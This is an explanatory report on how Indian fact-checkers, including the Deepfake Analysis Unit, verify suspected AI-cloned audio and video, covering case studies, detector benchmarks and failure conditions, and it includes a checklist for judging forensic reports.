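Only TrueMedia.org's tool flagged the face. Hive's result and ConTrails AI's finding that the lips and voice did not match are both consistent with real footage given a new soundtrack. BOOM also described the clip as a video overlaid with a cloned voice. Both expert teams noticed cuts in the footage, and abrupt cuts were known to cause suspicious results from TrueMedia.org's detectors.

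The majority among the GODDS models is weaker evidence than it looks, since 22 coin tosses would produce 14 or more heads about one time in seven. The team's observations carry more weight because readers can check them. At some moments the audio continues after Yunus appears to have stopped talking. DeFake's analysts also found his mouth out of sync through most of the video and thought the voice did not sound very much like his.

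It is also unclear whether this case met the three-tool threshold. The Quint names three tools that the DAU used before the expert stage, and only Loccus.ai and Hive gave positive results. The unit may have used other tools that the article omits, counted the newsroom's TrueMedia.org result, or escalated the file on its own judgement. The earlier Maliwal case did have three positive results. The Quint's *Deepfake Tech Used to Create This Call Between Swati Maliwal & Dhruv Rathee* reports positive results from Loccus.ai and TrueMedia.org, and ElevenLabs' classifier gave another.

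Ordinary reporting was especially useful for the Yunus clip. The Quint searched for news of his resignation and found only older reports that he had threatened to resign. News organisations around the world would have covered a national leader's resignation, so the lack of coverage is much stronger evidence than finding no mention of a narration job on an actor's social media.

The DAU's own wording can be careful enough to show which part of a video is fake. When it examined another clip of Sudha Murty, which Newschecker (2025) covered in April, it concluded that someone had used synthetic audio to manipulate original footage.

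### A checklist for judging an assessment report

- Look for separate findings on sound and picture, and for the seconds of the file that each one covers.
- Check what each score measures. A score of 26 out of 100 means a likely fake if the scale measures authenticity, and a likely genuine file if it measures fakery.
- Count independent suppliers instead of product names. Ask whether an aggregator or a second newsroom has used the same model or expert.
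- Find out how many tools the analysts ran, including those that found nothing.
- Set aside results from poor frames, very short samples or a classifier that recognises only one company's product. They do not show that a file is authentic.
- Replay at least one fault that the experts describe, such as a voice that continues over a closed mouth.
- Look for the original footage, and ask whether other outlets would have reported the event if it had happened.
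- Compare the verdict with the evidence. Proof of a cloned voice does not show that the picture is fake or identify the person who made the clip.

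## Why cloned voices are harder to confirm

Anyone can replay a video to check whether the voice continues while the speaker's mouth is closed. This check is impossible with an audio note, or with a cloned voice (synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person) played over still images. In a statement that Thomé published in October 2025, Raina said this lack of visual markers had made audio "especially challenging" to verify.

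Synthetic audio makes up much of the unit's work. Raina said the DAU saw more videos with synthetic audio tracks than deepfakes during the 2024 election. She added that detectors are less accurate when someone has mixed noise or music into the speech. After discussions with Raina, Singh reported in *Audio Spoof Detection for Indian setting* (2025) that by August 2025, Indian fact-checkers were dealing with fake audio more urgently than with fake visuals.

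The IT ministry's committee on deepfakes gathered evidence in January 2025, and in a report of 24 March the ministry told the Delhi High Court that fake audio tends to be hard to detect. ThePrint's *AI-driven scams & deepfakes targeting women on the rise* (2025) covers the report but does not name the source of that remark. Vajiram & Ravi's *Govt Report to Delhi HC Stresses Deepfake Content Disclosure & Labeling*, a summary for exam candidates, attributes it to the DAU but wrongly calls the unit the "Data Analysis Unit".

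### How software clones a voice

In text-to-speech cloning, the user supplies a script and a sample of the target's voice. Many systems then predict a spectrogram, which charts the energy at each frequency over time, and use a program called a vocoder to turn it into sound.

ConTrails AI identified voice conversion in one of the Sudha Murty clips. Kumar, Verma and More explain in *IndieFake Dataset* (2025) that this technique starts with a person's speech and keeps the words.

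The signs an analyst can hear depend on how the voice was cloned. A text-to-speech model generates the pauses and emphasis, and may stress the wrong word or mispronounce a local name. In voice conversion, a human performer supplies the rhythm and hesitations, so natural delivery is weak evidence that a recording is authentic. But the performer's accent or turns of phrase may survive the conversion, and someone who knows the target well could notice them.

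Some newer generators use a neural audio codec, which compresses speech into a string of codes and rebuilds the sound from them. In *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM*, Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made test fakes from real recordings using this step alone. The speaker and words stayed the same, but the codec left traces in the sound. Detectors trained on English examples often classified the Hindi fakes as real.

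These test files are fake only in a technical sense, because the speakers did say the words. If a detector flags a file for codec traces, the analyst still has to find out whether someone changed what the speaker said.

### What detectors measure

Detectors have long relied on the artifacts that vocoders leave, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026). Robotic delivery used to be another clue, but current models can produce long, emotionally expressive conversations.

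An audio detector can use preset measures of how energy divides between low and high frequencies, or it can learn its own features from the raw waveform. The University of California reported that a team at its Berkeley campus recorded error rates as low as 0% in the laboratory with learned features, but the team acknowledged that the method could be hard to understand without context. An analyst with a high audio score may therefore have no particular sound to offer readers as evidence.

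### How the traces get lost

*Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports one detector's results on 5.6 million recordings from ten public collections, so its performance can be compared across these conditions. The study was done by Neural Defend, the company that makes the detector, which is not among the DAU's documented partners. Because the company has an interest in good results, the conditions in which its detector failed are the most useful part of the study.

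Compression discards detail that people barely hear, and some of that detail may be evidence that a voice is synthetic. In the study, one round of compression did little harm to the detector's accuracy. The detector correctly classified 99.96% of recordings in the ASVspoof 5 collection after compression with Opus, which the study associates with WhatsApp.

Another collection contains fakes made by applying the same vocoders to speech from several sources. The detector missed about 0.5% of the fakes made from audiobooks, but 6.4% of those made from YouTube clips. Selvarajan and colleagues blame the higher miss rate on earlier compression and background noise.

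A separate collection of partly synthetic recordings isolates the effect of noise and echo. The detector caught 83% of the clean recordings, 78% of those with background noise, 61% with room echo and 56% with both.

Re-recording fake audio can make it much harder to detect. One detector caught 99.8% of the fakes in one collection when it received the original files, but only 58% after someone had played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them again. The loudspeaker, the room and the second microphone all alter the sound. Forensic teams receive such recordings. Tech Policy Press describes an alleged leak of a WhatsApp conversation involving Bolivia's former president Evo Morales, in which the analysts had only a recording of the audio playing on another device.

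Partly synthetic recordings were the hardest to detect. Selvarajan and colleagues used one collection in which software had rewritten phrases in real speech and another in which it had replaced single words. The table shows the share of fakes that the detector caught.

| Synthetic share of the clip | Rewritten phrases | Single-word edits |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 99.97% | Not tested |
| 50% or more | 95% | 93% |
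| 25–50% | 65% | 63% |
| 10–25% | 27% | 25% |
| Under 10% | 4% | 2% |

Five synthetic seconds make up about 8% of a one-minute speech, so a detector like this would usually miss the edit and would probably give the file a very low score. Half of the missed single-word edits scored 0.004 or less on a scale where 1 means fake. Lowering the threshold would therefore catch few of them, and a low score for a whole file is weak evidence about any one sentence in it.

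The single-word tests also suggest why this happens. The detector caught 31% of the edits made with one program and 37% of those made with another. When the researchers passed the entire edited file through a codec, the detector caught all of them. It evidently responded to traces spread across the whole file and largely missed the altered word.

An analyst can look for a short edit by scoring the recording in pieces, but the detector then has less audio to analyze in each piece. Short passages are difficult to interpret, as the Bachchan narration showed when a voice detector's result changed in the last 10 seconds. Some products don't accept very short files.

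Just before Maharashtra's 2024 state election, recordings surfaced that supposedly captured conversations involving the politician Supriya Sule, whom rivals accused of using bitcoin to influence the vote. According to Oneindia's *AI Voice Cloning Suspected In Leaked Audio Clips Involving Supriya Sule*, Hiya's experts divided the files into four-second segments, many of which scored as probably fake. They also reported unnatural changes in a speaker's voice and pauses that suggested someone had joined separate AI-generated segments.

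Other people can listen for the pauses, but a genuine recording will also contain joins if someone has cut it, so the case for cloning depends more on the scores and the changes in the voice. Sule called the clips fake, but her cousin and political rival Ajit Pawar said he recognised her voice, so their accounts did not settle the matter. Listeners in general are also unreliable. In research that Selvarajan and colleagues cite, people identified current synthetic speech as fake only about 69% of the time.

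### The "Manipur wants peace" clip

Expert analysis of the audio is sometimes inconclusive. Kulsum reported in *AI-generated video misrepresented as 'massive protests' in Manipur* (2024) that social media users shared a video in September 2024 as footage of mass protests in Manipur, a state in north-eastern India. BOOM described the video as a 16-second clip with five scenes of a rally, banners calling for peace, and protest slogans on the soundtrack.

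The Quint's *AI-Generated Visual Of Massive Protest in Manipur Shared as Real* credits the forensic analysis to ConTrails AI and reproduces the company's summary. The article does not mention the DAU, so The Quint requested the analysis itself from a company that also works with the unit.

In its *Results Summary*, ConTrails AI reported that the original soundtrack scored as possibly real. When the company isolated the voices and tested them alone, the result pointed to AI generation or manipulation, but with low confidence. Its analysts also noticed a helicopter sound at 14 seconds and crowd noise with too little random variation, and judged that someone had added sound effects. They concluded that AI manipulation of the audio was "not clear".

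The isolated voices may have scored higher because the chanting and effects had masked traces of synthesis. The separation software could also have added traces of its own. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues found in 2026 that detectors often mistake restored or converted real speech for fakes, according to a summary from Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute. An analyst could test for this by running the same separation software on a genuine protest recording of similar quality. If the genuine recording's score rose by as much, the higher score for the isolated voices would not be evidence of AI.

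Newschecker got a more definite result from another tool. Menon (2024), in *Visuals Showing A Massive Crowd Marching For Manipur Is Actually AI-Generated*, reported that TrueMedia.org had indicated AI-generated audio, but the article gives no score and does not mention isolating the voices. ConTrails AI's more cautious finding is easier to assess because it describes both tests and the specific sounds its analysts thought were effects.

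The evidence about the picture was much stronger. Hive rated it 99.9% likely to be AI-generated, and The Quint traced the clip to an Instagram post from 1 February 2024. The post's caption said that the images came from AI but did not address the sound. The Quint could therefore conclude that the video did not show a real protest, but the origin of the chanting remained unknown. If the same two scores had come from an audio note, there would have been no visual evidence to decide the case.

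### When a detector finds nothing

Results from ElevenLabs' own classifier are especially easy to misread. As the Yunus case showed, it recognises only speech generated with ElevenLabs, and it could miss even that in a degraded recording. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the company's website once claimed the classifier could also detect other providers' audio.

The restriction to one company's speech also makes the DAU's three-tool threshold harder to reach. If one of the five tools in the earlier example were ElevenLabs' classifier, a fake from another company's generator would need three positives from the other four. If each of those four caught 80% of fakes, the chance of escalation would fall from 94% to 82%. If each caught 40%, it would fall from 32% to 18%.

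Even a correct finding that a recording involved no AI does not identify the speaker. Tech Policy Press describes a case in which fact-checkers asked both whether the audio of a leaked call was synthetic and whether a Georgian cleric was really the person speaking. Experts check identity by comparing the recording with authentic samples of the supposed speaker's voice. In a case involving the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, one team also made its own AI clone of his voice to compare with the suspect file.

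Such comparisons require expertise and enough genuine speech from the person. National politicians usually have hours of recordings online, but a local candidate may not. Experts also need to know the language. A linguist who is a native Spanish speaker examined the grammar and rhythm of one supposed Morales recording and helped confirm that it was authentic.

### Laboratory scores and circulating audio

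A detector that does well on laboratory recordings may do badly on files that people share. Selvarajan and colleagues cite a finding that the AUC of open-source models was about 48% lower on the audio in the Deepfake-Eval-2024 collection than on earlier benchmarks. A drop that large would leave a detector that started with an AUC near 1 close to guessing. The best of eight commercial audio detectors classified 89% of files correctly and had an AUC of 0.93.

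Hiya's detector also did better on a benchmark than in a small trial. A public leaderboard gives it an equal error rate of 0.79% on ASVspoof 5. That is the rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real recordings. DW Innovation's *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test* describes an August 2025 trial of Hiya's free tool on ten samples in several languages. The tool got four right and three wrong, and was inconclusive on three. Ten files are too few for a reliable error rate, and the free tool may not match the version on the leaderboard. Still, the trial is a reason for caution about Hiya's scores, which Indian newsrooms cite in their fact-checks.

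DW Innovation's journalists also found that when only part of a clip was synthetic, Hiya's overall percentage could conflict with its timeline of the recording. An analyst should check the timeline before quoting the percentage. On another free platform, DeepFake-O-Meter, six audio models sometimes gave scores ranging from 0.1% to 99% for the same file.

### Tests on Indian languages

TrueMedia.org said in its *FAQ* that its tool worked in all languages but analysed non-English audio "with varying results". That qualification is important for a tipline that serves speakers of Hindi, Tamil and Telugu.

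Singh and researchers at IIT Madras trained detectors on English speech and tested them on unfamiliar collections. One model, Conformer, correctly classified 83.2% of 54,000 English samples but only 51.7% of 1,000 Marathi samples. Sampling error on 1,000 clips is about three percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap. However, the Marathi clips may have come from very few generators, so an unfamiliar generator could explain the lower accuracy instead of the language.

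Results for other languages support that caution. The same model scored 100% on 1,000 samples each of Croatian and Latvian, and its 86.9% on Italian was higher than its score on English. Singh concluded that an unfamiliar language does not necessarily make detection harder. She also found that accuracy on genuine recordings fell in every unfamiliar collection, which creates a risk that a fact-checker will call a real recording fake.

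Other research disagrees on how well detectors work across languages. *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* reports that large speech models fine-tuned only on English stayed accurate in other languages, and that realistic fakes were the main difficulty. *AUDDT*, a study of a widely used detector, reports that its accuracy fell severely on unfamiliar languages and on speech from outside the laboratory. The results may differ because of how much varied speech each model had processed before it learned to detect fakes.

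Accent can affect detection even within English. Kumar and colleagues built a collection of real and cloned speech from 50 Indian speakers of English, in clips of about five seconds. A detector called RawNet3, trained on some of these speakers, was right 94% of the time on others. When trained instead on ASVspoof 2021, a standard collection, it was right only 57% of the time on the Indian speakers. With that same training, it did almost as badly, at 58%, on English speech without Indian speakers, so accent was probably only part of the problem.

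The widest range of results comes from IndicSynth, a collection of synthetic speech in 12 Indian languages. Three older detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 had equal error rates from 8% to 93% when its samples were paired with real speech. Since guessing gives 50%, a rate of 93% means that the detector usually rated fakes as more genuine than real speech. This can happen when the real recordings contain noise that the detector treats as a sign of fakery.

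Neural Defend's detector did far better in November 2026. Selvarajan and colleagues ran it on all of IndicSynth's Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu clips, and it caught 741,577 of 741,594 fakes. This is good evidence that the detector rarely misses these particular fakes. But IndicSynth contains no real speech and the company did not add any, so the test does not measure how often the detector flags genuine Indian speech.

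In another of the company's tests, its detector wrongly flagged 22% of real Polish recordings, but no more than 4.4% of those in any of the other seven languages. On Hindi clips from social media, it passed 99.7% of the real ones but caught only 79% of the fakes. Those clips are closer to what a tipline receives than IndicSynth's files are, because they had been through social platforms and came from unknown generators.

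### What Aurigin.ai was meant to add

When announcing the October 2025 integration of Aurigin.ai's audio engine, Thomé promised that it would quickly flag suspicious recordings, provide a score to compare with other tools' results, and allow more files to be processed. The company claimed 97.7% accuracy and support for 40 languages, according to Biometric Update.

Aurigin.ai combines several kinds of evidence, including watermarks, voiceprint matching and analysis of whether the content is deceptive. Analysts need to know which of these contributed to a score, because a voiceprint match concerns who is speaking, and content analysis, such as that done by TrueMedia.org's transcript model, gives little evidence that software made the sound.

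Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, has since tested the engine. Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark* covered the first results in May 2026. According to Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, suppliers' own accuracy figures are not comparable because each company chooses its test files and threshold. Podonos therefore kept the correct answers private and scored every system on the same 4,524 clips, half real and half made with modern commercial voice-cloning tools.

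Aurigin.ai classified 96.75% of the clips correctly. It flagged 1.5% of the real recordings and missed 5% of the fakes. In Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, an expanded edition with 16 systems, Hive flagged 2.4% of real recordings and missed 30.5% of fakes. On this evidence, Aurigin.ai gave the DAU an audio detector that misses far fewer fakes than Hive's and raises slightly fewer false alarms. When Aurigin.ai flags a clip as fake and Hive does not, Hive's result should count for little.

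Many competitors now reach a similar level. By late October 2026, 13 of the 28 systems Podonos had tested scored above 95%. All the clips were in English, so the benchmark does not test Aurigin.ai's claim to work in 40 languages or its performance on noisy Hindi or Tamil voice notes.
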